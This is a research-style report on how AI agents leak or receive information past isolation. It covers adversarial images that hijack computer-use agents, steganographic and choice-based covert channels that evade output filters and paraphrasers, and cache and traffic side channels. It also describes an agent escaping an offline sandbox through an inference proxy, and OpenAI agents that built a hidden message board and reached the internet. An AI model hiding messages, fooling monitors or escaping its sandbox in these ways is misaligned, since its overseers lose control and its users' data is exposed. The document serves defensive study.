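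Computer-use agents make such pictures more dangerous, because the agents work from screenshots and the harness carries out whatever clicks, keystrokes or commands the model chooses. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a picture on the screen could take control of such an agent. They used Windows Agent Arena, a test environment for agents that operate a Windows computer, and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision models, which anyone can download.

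The altered picture was either part of the desktop background or an image in a social media post, and it took up about a seventh of the screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues tried to make the agent issue either a command that used up the computer's memory or one that opened a pornographic website. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model's output matched the intended command exactly.

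The researchers first prepared pictures for a single user request and a single screen. These worked every time with that request and screen, and sometimes with a different request, but never on a different screen. They then prepared pictures using 12 requests and 12 screens together, which made the pictures far more robust. The table gives the range of success rates across the two settings and the two commands. A model's temperature controls how random its choice of words is, and at zero it always picks the most likely word.

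| What was new to the attacker | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90–93% |
| The request and the rest of the screen | 100% | 75–90% |
| The request, the screen and the software that labels buttons and text for the model | 40–98% | 24–71% |

In another test, the agent came across the picture partway through a task. The user asked for a summary of the latest posts on a social media site, so the agent first had to open a browser and find the site. On screens the researchers had not used to prepare the picture, the picture worked 42% or 67% of the time at temperature 0, depending on the command.

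None of these tests involved stealing data. Aichberger and colleagues warn that an altered picture could make an agent send out private files, but they infer this from the two commands they tried. The inference is reasonable because the harness would run any command in the right format, but a longer or more complicated command might be harder to produce from a picture.

Seip and Hein (2026) studied a subtler kind of influence in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*. Their agent shopped on a mock website that displayed five products. The attacker was a seller who could alter only the photo of his own product and could not control its position or which products appeared beside it. The photo still had to show the real product, and no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%.

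Models give more weight to some parts of their input than to others. Seip and Hein adjusted the photo to attract as much of this weight as possible, rather than to force a particular output. The agent then chose the product with the altered photo 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% with the unaltered photo, the rate expected by chance with five products. The model Kimi-VL chose it at least 96% of the time, while EvoCUA chose it 64% to 75% of the time, depending on how the agent was set up.

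### Whether the pictures work on other models

All these attacks depend on knowing the model. Aichberger and colleagues designed one image to attack three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it succeeded at least 92% of the time on each. It did not transfer effectively to a fourth version in the same family, which they had left out when designing the image.

*MissClick* (2026) tested the models that turn an instruction into a position on the screen for the agent to click. Pictures prepared against one such model, UGround, made another, OS-Atlas, click where the attacker wanted in only 8.7% of cases, and the rate in the opposite direction was 3.4%. Pictures designed only to make the other model miss worked more often, 39% of the time on OS-Atlas and 17% on UGround. An attacker who doesn't know the model can therefore disrupt an agent much more easily than control it.

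The companies behind the leading commercial agents generally keep their models private, which gives them some protection because Seip and Hein needed full access to a model to prepare their photos. But the photos also worked on fine-tuned versions of that model. Many companies build agents by adapting a model that anyone can download, so an attacker could prepare a photo using the original without seeing the company's version.

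Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people use such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This estimate is a little misleading because the risk is uneven across users. A picture that works almost every time on one model may do nothing on the rest, so the number of victims depends mainly on how many people use the same downloadable model. The attacker also has to get the picture onto their screens. In these tests, the desktop icons never covered the altered part of the background, and the altered post always came first in the feed.

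### Limiting what the agent sees and does

A screenshot includes everything on the screen, whether or not the task requires it. An agent with no permission to open someone's email can still read a notification that appears in the corner, and the harness will send it to the inference server with the rest of the image. Developers can reduce this exposure by giving the agent its own desktop or browser profile, with a plain background, no notifications and no other windows. This also removes the altered wallpaper in Aichberger and colleagues' experiment.

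It does not remove pictures that belong to the task. An agent can't compare products without looking at the shop's page, and in Seip and Hein's experiment that page was on a site the user trusted. They point out that current safeguards tend to filter text or restrict the agent to approved websites, neither of which would stop a seller's altered photo on a reputable site. The developer could give the agent only a written description of each page, but then the agent couldn't do any job that depends on appearance, and planted text would still reach it.

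Aichberger and colleagues suggest a separate checking program that receives the user's request and the agent's proposed action but none of the images. An altered picture couldn't influence the checker directly. If the user has asked for a summary of social media posts and the agent tries to open a pornographic website, the mismatch is good grounds for the checker to block it. They propose this for future work and did not test it.

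The checker would be much less help to the shopper, because buying something is what the user asked the agent to do. Where Microsoft can't adequately detect or block a harmful effect, its last resort is to require the user's explicit consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. A shopper who had to approve the purchase would see a real product with a normal-looking photo, and would have little reason to suspect that the photo had influenced the agent's choice.

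## Why does filtering for known encodings leave a channel open?

Filters on an agent's output usually look for things a developer anticipated, such as a password, a common format for encoded data or the name of a confidential project. They can miss a secret in an unfamiliar format, or one that leaves in a message with no encoded text.

### An encoding, a hidden signal and a choice

Suppose an agent has read the price that its company will bid for a contract, and the agent also writes to an outside supplier.

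The agent could write the price in a recognisable encoding, such as a standard format for sending binary data as text. The result looks odd to a person, but a filter that supports the format can convert it back and compare it with the price. But there are many possible formats, because an agent that writes code can combine existing ones or make up its own. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) found hundreds of encoding formats in the public trail of the July 2026 incident, some simple and some with several layers. A developer would probably not have been able to list them all beforehand.

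The agent could instead hide a signal in an ordinary-looking message or file, such as invisible characters in a text or slight variations in the colours of a chart. Researchers call this steganography. A filter can often destroy such a signal without finding it, by removing the invisible characters or redrawing the chart with fewer colours. In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested a filter that removed invisible formatting characters from a model's replies, and it destroyed all 104 messages they had hidden that way. Signals in the choice of words are much harder to find. Dimgba and Williams point to cryptographic methods that leave the probabilities of a model's wording unchanged, so the text alone contains no statistical trace of the signal.

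Or the agent could send a true, relevant message with no hidden characters, and the recipient could learn something from the agent's choice of that message over another. For example, the agent might offer the supplier one of eight equally convenient meeting dates. If the supplier has come to associate later dates with a high price, the date reveals something about the bid. A filter would find nothing to decode or strip out. Simmons's prisoners had to agree on their convention in advance, but Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, found that agents with no such agreement could convey a protected fact in messages that a monitor had approved.

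There is no sharp boundary between a hidden signal and an ordinary choice. A filter can swap synonyms without changing the message much, but changing a date could make a supplier arrive on the wrong day.

### How much a choice can carry

If an agent can send any one of *k* acceptable messages, its choice carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a choice among the eight dates carries at most three.

Phan (2015), in *Model Counting Modulo Theories*, sets out a short proof for computer programs, which applies equally well here. Let *S* be the secret and *M* the message that the recipient sees. As in the formula for capacity, the information that gets through is H(*S*) − H(*S* | *M*). It has the same value if *S* and *M* change places:

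H(*S*) − H(*S* | *M*) = H(*M*) − H(*M* | *S*) ≤ H(*M*) ≤ log₂ *k*

The first inequality holds because H(*M* | *S*) is an amount of uncertainty, which cannot be negative. The second holds because the uncertainty about which of *k* messages will arrive is at most log₂ *k*, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent turns the secret into a message. Encryption, compression or a private codebook can change which message stands for which secret, but the recipient still receives one of *k* messages and so can distinguish at most *k* cases.

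Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, reaches the same figure by considering a recipient who gets one guess at the secret. The recipient's best strategy is to assign one guess to each possible message. Suppose the secret is a four-digit PIN and all 10,000 values are equally likely. Without a message, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 10,000. Eight possible messages can lead to at most eight different guesses, so the chance is at most 8 in 10,000.

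A developer applying the bound has to include in *k* every possibility the recipient can observe. If the agent can offer one of eight dates and write in either the morning or the afternoon, there are 16 possibilities, which can carry up to four bits. If it can also choose not to write, there are 17 possibilities.

The limit also grows with each message. At three bits each, 86 messages can carry a 256-bit key. How quickly a real exchange approaches the limit depends on what the messages reveal. Smith compares a password checker, which answers whether a guess is right, with a program that answers whether the guess is too high. Each answer carries at most one bit. But an attacker who learns whether each guess is too high can halve the possibilities every time and find a four-digit PIN in 14 questions, while trying PINs one by one may take thousands.

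For ordinary prose, the bound offers little protection because *k* is so large. A page with 40 places where either of two wordings would work has 2⁴⁰ possible versions, more than a trillion, so it can carry 40 bits. The agent can also choose which facts to include and in what order. A developer can make *k* small by restricting the agent to a few fixed answers, but a filter that lets most prose through leaves *k* large.

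### Judging a message by its meaning

Using another language model to judge what each message means could avoid the need for lists of encodings, but Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved in *LLM Censorship* that such a filter cannot give a guarantee.

The argument starts from the premise that a forbidden text is still forbidden after encryption if the recipient can decrypt it. For any harmless sentence, such as one about the weather, some reversible rule would turn a forbidden text into exactly that sentence. The filter cannot determine from the sentence whether the agent used such a rule, or whether the recipient can reverse it. To be certain of stopping every disguised text, it would have to block the sentence about the weather and, by the same reasoning, every other message. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit all messages or none.

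The proof assumes that the model can apply any rule it is given and that the filter has no information about what the recipient knows. In practice, the sender and recipient need to share the rule, and most sentences about the weather contain no hidden message. The result therefore means that no filter is certain to catch every leak, though one might still catch most leaks.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a problem that remains even if the filter classifies every message correctly. Someone can obtain forbidden material in pieces that are each acceptable alone, then combine them. A filter that examines messages one at a time cannot detect this, so a defender needs some record of what has already gone out.

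### A monitor that keeps count

Alfredo Metere's egress reference monitor, published in May 2026, keeps such a record. Most filters check whether a message contains something forbidden. Metere's monitor also estimates how much hidden information an acceptable-looking message could carry, and alters the message to reduce that amount. All of the agent's outgoing messages are supposed to pass through it. Metere assumes that an attacker may control the agent but not the computer that runs the monitor.

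The monitor first normalises text by removing invisible characters, standardising letters that look alike but have different codes, and putting the fields of structured data into a fixed order. A reader would notice no difference, so Metere has the monitor make these changes from the day it is installed. Later stages alter spacing and punctuation and replace interchangeable words with one standard choice. These changes can damage legitimate messages, for instance by disturbing the layout of a table, so at first the monitor only logs what it would have changed.

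The monitor reduces each colour in an image from 256 levels to 64. This changes no value by more than two levels and removes signals hidden in the smallest colour differences. Signals that use larger differences would survive, which Metere accepts because removing them would start to visibly alter the image. The monitor also removes sounds that people cannot hear, and sends batches of images in an order that the agent does not control.

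Some programs need their images to arrive unchanged. Metere doubts that any classifier can reliably distinguish a real picture from data drawn as a picture, so the monitor relies on signatures instead. When the system starts, an auditor lists the kinds of media the organisation is authorised to send and the signing keys the monitor should trust. The monitor leaves files with a valid signature unchanged and alters everything else. The signature identifies who is responsible for the file, but an attacker who takes over an authorised program can make it sign anything until it restarts.

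The monitor tags sensitive values as they enter the system and looks for them in outgoing messages. At first it blocks only what is very likely to be a password or similar credential. Metere concedes that tags cannot follow data through a model, which may transform it. In the earlier example of the number 7,316, the monitor could recognise the number itself but would probably miss its square.

The running account is meant to cover what the tags miss. For each message, a scanner estimates how many hidden bits it might contain, and the monitor subtracts them from an allowance for that destination. The allowance refills over time, so it limits the rate of a leak even if nobody recognises the encoding. Metere set the scanner to overestimate, which is the safer error, but an attachment with no hidden data can then use up the allowance. For the account to be a true upper limit, the scanner would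 have to count every choice open to the agent, including which date to offer the supplier, and no scanner could work that out from the message alone.

### What Metere's tests measured

Metere tested the monitor with 15 encoders, programs that hide random secrets in text, images, sound or the timing of messages. Each encoder had a matching decoder that tried to recover the secret from whatever the monitor let through. He then calculated how much information the decoder's output contained about the secret.

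With every stage active, 14 of the 15 channels carried no information. The remaining channel was the average brightness of an image. The monitor could close it only by making every image equally bright, which would ruin the images, so it rounds brightness to one of eight levels. Each image can still carry up to three bits, and a test sender that used one bit per image still worked.

The results for text depended heavily on the settings:

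| Where the secret was hidden | Default settings | Every stage active |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters, order of data fields | Closed | Closed |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms, a standard encoding | Fully open, but flagged every time | Closed |
| Timing of messages | Not measured | Closed |

To close the timing channel, the monitor had to release messages at a constant rate, which delays them. Rounding the sending times was less disruptive but left about a fifth of the channel open.

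A zero in these tests means that a particular decoder recovered no measurable information, and most of the text tests ran for 20 trials. Metere wrote both the encoders and the defence, and the encoders did not switch methods when one failed. In a separate test of wording, he tried synonyms, contractions, and the choice between active and passive voice. The monitor did well on these because it converts a fixed set of such alternatives to a standard form. None of the text tests involved a choice between different facts. Metere also offers a version in which a language model rephrases the whole message, which should remove more variation, but he left it out of the benchmark because its results are hard to reproduce.

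He also has a commercial interest in the results, because the monitor is part of Enclawed, his software for running agents, which he describes as ready for production. His testing method is still good, since other researchers can add their own encoders and measure what gets through. But his results apply only to the 15 encoders he tested, and an agent may use a different one.

### The cost to useful output

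Dimgba and Williams measured how rewriting affects honest messages. They hid short secrets in replies from two language models, then had a third model rewrite either every reply or only those that a detector flagged. They tested the detector on a sensitive setting and on a cautious one, which was intended to disturb about 1% of honest replies. Each figure in the table is out of 104.

| | Rewrite everything | Sensitive detector | Cautious detector |
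|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets stopped: hidden in a few synonyms | 103 | 72 | 1 |
| Secrets stopped: hidden throughout the wording | 104 | 104 | 51 |
| Honest replies rewritten | 104 | 35 | 1 |

The rewriting worked almost every time, but the cautious detector rarely triggered it for secrets hidden in synonym choices, which were only one to four bits long and left little trace. Stopping most of them meant also changing at least a third of the honest replies.

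It is less clear how much harm the changes did. The rewritten honest replies scored about 0.96 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. But the same model did the rewriting and calculated the score, and Dimgba and Williams warn that such scores cannot be used to verify facts or check that code works. A reply with one wrong digit might still score very well.

In an earlier experiment, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives when all of a model's answers are paraphrased. They built several ways of hiding messages in the answers and had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the results. Under the right conditions, even their best methods got at most about three bits per kilobyte of text past the paraphraser. The quality of the answers fell by 8% on a set of general instructions and very little on mathematics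 questions. The models are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that paraphrasing can work than of how well it would work today.

Even a good paraphraser has to preserve the substance of a text. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes instructions for a model that rewrites text to remove hidden information. The model must replace the wording, sentence structure and punctuation but keep every fact. If the original gives "roughly 37%", the new version must give the same figure with the same degree of uncertainty. So if an agent could reasonably have estimated 36% or 38%, its choice of 37% survives the rewrite.

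Roger and Greenblatt discuss similar cases. The paraphraser may not be able to think of another example that illustrates a text's idea as well, or may not know whether it can safely swap two steps in a program. These cases are harder because the paraphraser has to be a weaker model than the one it checks, since a more capable paraphraser might understand the hidden message and preserve it.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) gives the corresponding theorem. Even an ideal paraphraser, which removes every trace of the original wording, leaves a channel whose capacity can be as high as the entropy of the meaning. With *k* acceptable things to say, that capacity is again at most log₂ *k* bits. Real senders should fall short of the limit, partly because a reader can't always tell exactly which meaning was intended.

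Filters also have trouble with sensitive meaning that nobody has tried to hide. In *Beyond Refusal* (2026), two safety classifiers almost completely failed to detect it, scoring 0.01 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Having a model edit the answers worked better. Across 13 models, editing reduced the average leakage rate from 0.78 to 0.51 with a fairly small 9.8% loss of usefulness, but about half of the answers still leaked something.

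A developer can get a firmer guarantee against leaks by accepting less useful answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) analyses a mechanism that randomly returns the model's real answer only some of the time, so an observer can infer less from any answer. This puts a mathematical limit on the leak, but the answers become less useful on average as the chance of getting a real one falls.

### What filters can still stop

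Filters are still useful. A simple scanner can stop an agent that pastes a password into a search query because the task seems to call for it, since the agent isn't hiding anything. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested a filter that could delete parts of an answer or refuse to give it, but could not rewrite it. When given explicit instructions about what the answer was allowed to reveal, the filter suppressed disclosures but also refused more often. Many developers will find it difficult to write such instructions for an agent with a broad job.

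Filters also make a deliberate leak harder, because the agent has to use a less convenient method that the filter doesn't recognise but the recipient can still read. Detection has some value even when the filter blocks nothing. With Metere's default settings, four kinds of hidden text got through, but each left a log entry that could have led an operator to stop the agent.

This protects large secrets most, as the Orange Book's limits did. At Roger and Greenblatt's three bits per kilobyte, the 16-megabyte archive from the earlier example would need about 43 gigabytes of text, which somebody would surely notice. A 256-bit key would need only 85 kilobytes, or about 14,000 words, which a busy agent could write during a long job. Developers do better to keep secrets this short out of the model's context altogether. Anthropic's decision to move access tokens out of the sandbox's reach helps because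 the model's choice of words can't reveal a token it has never read.

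## Can the connection to the model be a channel in its own right?

Filters inspect the messages an agent sends to the outside world, but usually not the connection between the agent and its model, which has to stay open for the agent to work.

The connection to the model can defeat isolation in several ways. The model may have tools on both sides of a boundary, or the inference server may fetch material for an agent that has no internet access. In both cases, information crosses only if the agent acts. Outsiders may also learn from how fast the server responds or how much data it sends, without help from the agent or its user.

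### One context with tools on both sides

As the example of the number 7,316 showed, a model can connect two environments that have no network link between them. The number of possible routes grows quickly as the developer adds tools. With one tool in each of five separate parts of a system, a model can carry information from any part to any other, which makes 20 routes. A firewall between the parts doesn't block these routes, because the traffic runs between the harness and each tool, as the developer intended.

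Willison (2026) described such a mixture in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*. Code in ChatGPT's sandbox could not make ordinary internet requests, but package managers could download software through internal proxies, and a separate tool with more privileges could fetch files from some public addresses.

A leak can happen during ordinary work, for example when an agent searches the web for an error message that contains a customer's name. A developer therefore has to decide what information each context may combine, as well as what each tool may reach. One option is to split the job between two agents with separate contexts and let only a short, fixed form pass between them. Another is to finish the web research first and remove the web tools before the agent opens any private files. Reading the files first and then disconnecting the sandbox doesn't work,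 because their contents are still in the context. Both options make the agent less useful, since it can no longer look up an unfamiliar term it finds in a private file.

The connection to the model can also weaken the sandbox if the harness runs inside it. The sandbox then needs a route to the inference server and a credential for using it, and code that the model writes may be able to use both. If the harness runs outside, the sandbox can run without a network connection.

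### An inference server as a confused deputy

Prime Intellect, a company that makes software for training and testing agents, found this problem by accident. Its *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment meant to prepare for tests of monitors, which watch an agent as it works and can stop it. The researchers started by giving an agent a task that should have been impossible. It had to find a code word from a later version of a software project, but they gave it only the first version, deleted the later history and turned off web access.

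They tried three models at various settings. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro at its highest reasoning setting submitted the correct word.

The agent had found that its commands could not reach any outside site but could reach a proxy that passed requests to OpenAI's inference server. It wrote its own requests to the proxy, using the credential meant for ordinary calls to the model. These requests had the server search the web and fetch public pages from GitHub. The agent also called other copies of the model to help with the search. The sandbox itself never connected to GitHub, so a firewall around it had no GitHub connection to block.

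The server was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The credential was genuine, the proxy was meant to forward the agent's requests, and fetching a file for a customer is a normal part of the service. Nothing in such a request shows that the caller is an agent that should be offline.

Prime Intellect calls the behaviour a reward hack, meaning the agent succeeded in a way the test's designers did not intend. The prompt may have encouraged this by instructing the agent to use the "contents and capabilities available in the task environment" and to keep investigating until it had concrete evidence. The proxy was arguably one of those capabilities. Prime Intellect checked the run records and found no sign that the models had accessed anything beyond the intended public material.

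One success is weak evidence of how often agents do this, especially as Prime Intellect does not give the number of runs, but it proves that the route existed. The agent used the route to bring information in. An agent with private data could probably have sent some of it out in the addresses of the pages it requested, much as EchoLeak did in the addresses of images.

Before publishing, Prime Intellect notified several organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. These organisations often test early versions of models with fewer safeguards. Prime Intellect also changed its own testing framework so that the developer's list of permitted sites applies to the sandbox, web searches the provider runs, and any address the server is asked to fetch. The proxy now removes forbidden addresses from a request before it reaches the provider. Meridian Labs made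 similar changes to Inspect, another testing framework.

Prime Intellect then examined software that companies use to run their own inference servers. Several of these programs would fetch any address a caller supplied, so a malicious caller might have used them to reach machines on the company's internal network. Prime Intellect reported the weaknesses and says the developers have since dealt with all of them. TensorRT LLM and NVIDIA Dynamo now turn off remote fetching by default. SGLang added an optional list of permitted sites, and vLLM already had one, but these lists protect only the operators who use them.

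### What a shared cache reveals

The remaining leaks are side channels, so the person whose information escapes does not have to cooperate. By contrast, *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a covert channel through a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. This channel needs a compromised component in the serving software to act as the sender.

Before a model can answer, the server has to process the whole prompt as a series of short pieces of text called tokens. The results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words produce the same results up to the point where they differ. Servers store these results in a KV cache and reuse them, which saves a lot of computation when agents resend a long conversation with every request.

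*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains why sharing the cache between customers leaks information. The server divides a prompt into blocks of tokens, *b*₀, *b*₁ and so on, and gives each block a label calculated with a hash function H:

*h*₀ = H(*b*₀)

*h*ⱼ = H(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *b*ⱼ)

Each label depends on all the text up to that point, but not on who sent it. When a customer's prompt begins with the same text as someone else's, the server reuses the cached labels instead of computing them again, so it answers sooner. The customer can infer from the fast answer that somebody recently sent the same text.

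Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, tested whether a customer could use this to reconstruct prompts they had never seen. They ran Meta's Llama 2 model on their own server with SGLang, which gave priority to requests that matched the most cached text, so the order of the replies showed whether a guess was right. The attacker used another language model to suggest likely next tokens, then tested them to reconstruct the prompt one token at a time. The table gives averages over three collections of prompts.

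| What the attacker already knew | Prompts recovered at least in part | Share of the text recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 81% |
| The template, but not the user's details | 99% | 99% |
| The user's details, but not the template | 98% | 91% |

The success rates include partial recoveries. In one collection of 180 irregularly written prompts from an online marketplace, an attacker with no prior knowledge recovered only 56 completely and failed on 22.

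Short secrets were again the easiest to steal. When the attacker knew the template of a prompt asking for health advice, it took 60 requests to find the user's gender, age, weight and height. Recovering a whole prompt without knowing any of it beforehand took between about 1,500 and 4,800 requests on average, depending on the collection.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. With more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second, the server ran out of memory and deleted the cached text, which made recovery much worse. A large commercial service also runs on many machines, so a guess may reach one that does not hold the victim's data. Wu and colleagues left tests on public services to future work. They expect that moving caches to larger storage would help an attacker on a busy server.

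The researchers concluded that the attack works only if cached data lasts long enough, customers can tell when the server reuses it, and customers can send many finely controlled requests. They reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By publication, ByteDance had acknowledged the problem and discussions with SGLang were under way.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for shared caches in real services in September and October 2024. They sent a long random prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. If the service consistently answered the second prompt faster than entirely new prompts, the accounts shared a cache. Seven of 17 providers shared caches across all their users. OpenAI was one of them, but only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as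 search.

At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues contacted them, and OpenAI fixed its shared cache. The researchers could tell whether someone had sent a text they already knew, but they could not reconstruct unknown prompts in practice. They would have needed to detect one extra cached token reliably. Each guess also entered the cache, where they could later mistake it for the victim's text.

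### Separate caches and what they cost

A server can separate its customers by adding a different secret value, or salt, to each customer's first label, so that *h*₀ = H(salt, *b*₀). Every later label depends on the first, so none of them will match another customer's. vLLM offers this option. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI now keeps a separate cache for each organisation. Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, except on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, where it separates them only by organisation.

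Resellers can undo this separation. Many send all their customers' requests through one account with the provider, which then treats the customers as one. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs for running such a service. None gave each customer a separate provider account by default, and with a shared account all five let one customer detect another's cached text. The providers report how many tokens came from the cache, so the researchers didn't need to measure response times.

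They also tested OpenRouter, a large reseller, using pairs of accounts they controlled. They found leaks between accounts for 12 of 28 popular models, which handled about a third of the traffic on the list. Most of the other results were inconclusive. On one commercial route, they recovered eight unknown words in a row, choosing each from four candidates. This amounted to only 16 bits and took 258 requests, including checks, but it shows that reconstruction can work outside a laboratory server.

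Resellers cannot easily give every customer a separate provider account. Anthropic, for example, allows an organisation at most 100 workspaces. Sun and colleagues want providers to let resellers mark each request with a customer identity and to guarantee that they will keep each customer's cache separate.

Researchers disagree about how much of caching's benefit is lost when users have separate caches. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026) argues that they lose most of it. The second view is probably stronger for agents, since a coding agent's standard instructions and tool descriptions can run to thousands of tokens and are the same for every user. In a simulation with such instructions, Sun and colleagues found that complete separation cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much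 as sharing. If customers shared only the public instructions, the cost rose by just 1.7% to 2.5%. This seems a good compromise, provided the operator never labels private text as public.

Gu and colleagues suggested another approach, sharing the cache but delaying fast answers so that they look like slow ones. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed that this is not enough, because when the server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it starts earlier. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests in the queue finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker with requests in the queue can detect this speedup even if the server delays the answer to the original request.

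Sun and Xiao replayed traffic from a real service on one server, at up to half its capacity. A single test almost always revealed whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache. They also proved more generally that under noninterference, where customers can learn nothing from each other's cached text, customers cannot get faster or cheaper answers from that text, and only the provider can keep the savings. Sun and Xiao recommend separate caches for groups that do not trust each other.

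Giving each organisation its own cache does not isolate agents that work for the same organisation. If one agent deliberately used the cache to signal to another, the side channel would become a covert channel. The cache studies tested only victims who were not cooperating with the attacker, so they do not show whether agents would do this. But a developer who needs to isolate agents should give each one its own cache.

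### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who is not a customer can also learn from the connection by watching the network. Many services send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but adds only a constant to the length of each piece. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used this to find the length of each token in an answer, which gives clues to the words.

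In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked whether an observer could tell what a conversation was about from the sizes and timing of the pieces. The observer might be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, and sends nothing to the model.

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic and tested them on unseen versions of the question.

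For 17 of the models, the researchers projected that a classifier could find a fifth of the conversations on the target topic with no false alarms (100% precision), even if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned that topic.

That 100% is less certain than it sounds, because they projected it from much smaller tests. If each test included a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343, one false alarm would correspond to 4.27 in every 10,000 conversations. A classifier that found half of the target conversations would then flag 0.5 real ones for every 4.27 false ones, so its precision would be 0.5 / 4.77, or 10.5%. The study reports this figure for several models at that detection rate, so the difference between 100% and 10.5% may come from a single misclassified question. McDonald and Bar Or warn that real traffic could give different results, although they found that classifiers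 improved with more training data.

The researchers tested three fixes on GPT-4o mini, which was both vulnerable and unusually hard to protect. The scores combine how many target conversations a classifier finds with how many false alarms it raises, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to vary the size of each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
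| Add fake pieces at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending several tokens together worked much better for most other models. Adding fake pieces kept answers fast but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

Microsoft's own summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the remaining risk on its Azure service after random padding as no longer practical. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that assessment because finding a rare topic requires an extremely low rate of false alarms. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini on Azure scored 93.4% without padding, but a classifier that found a tenth of the target conversations had a projected precision of only 2.3%. Better classifiers could still change Microsoft's assessment.

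OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral all used random padding, as Cloudflare had done after earlier work by Weiss and colleagues. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. The iTnews article *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

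Padding does not remove every pattern in the timing. Some servers generate text faster by guessing several tokens ahead, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an observer used these patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. At a low temperature, the observer was right more than 75% of the time with each of four token-guessing methods, compared with 2% by chance.

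McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions, and they expect long agent sessions to reveal more. But an agent that works unattended has little need to receive its model's output a few words at a time. Its developer can have the server send each response whole, so an observer sees only the response's total size and how long it took.

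## What have agents done when they were meant to be isolated?

Nobody told the agent in Prime Intellect's experiment to get around its isolation. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately also began to communicate without being asked. In October, OpenAI tested its defences by asking separated agents to communicate. Success in such a test shows that an agent can cross a boundary, but not that it would try unasked. The earlier cases are better evidence of whether agents would try, although they come from unusual conditions.

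### Notes in a package store

When OpenAI trains and tests its models, it runs their code in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. In the spring of 2026, agents in these sandboxes could still install software from a package store, an internal server that fetched packages from the internet. OpenAI gave many of the agents the same login.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. In its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do, it considered that an agent in another sandbox might have the file. It left a note in the store asking for the file, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the agent thought this was unlikely to work.

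The next day, other agents exploring the store found notes like this one and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents didn't need to hack anything, because the shared login already let them write to the store. In Kemmerer's terms, the store's contents were an attribute that every agent could read and modify. Starting an exchange, often the hard part of using a covert channel, was easy here because the first note was in plain English and stayed in place until another agent found it.

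By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with the help of information from the board. OpenAI had several chances to notice what was going on:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to agents using the store | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
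| 5 July | The store had gone down under the volume of activity, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the store's credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and, a day later, connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June recognised that the agents had improvised a message board and were using the store to reach other parts of the network. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, so network scanning may have looked normal. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or see why it mattered. It now thinks some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

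### How the board came back

Rebuilding the store erased the messages. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new jobs and restricted the requests that agents could make. But by 8 July the agents had a new board. They put their messages in folder names, since they could create folders with only the permissions needed to install software.

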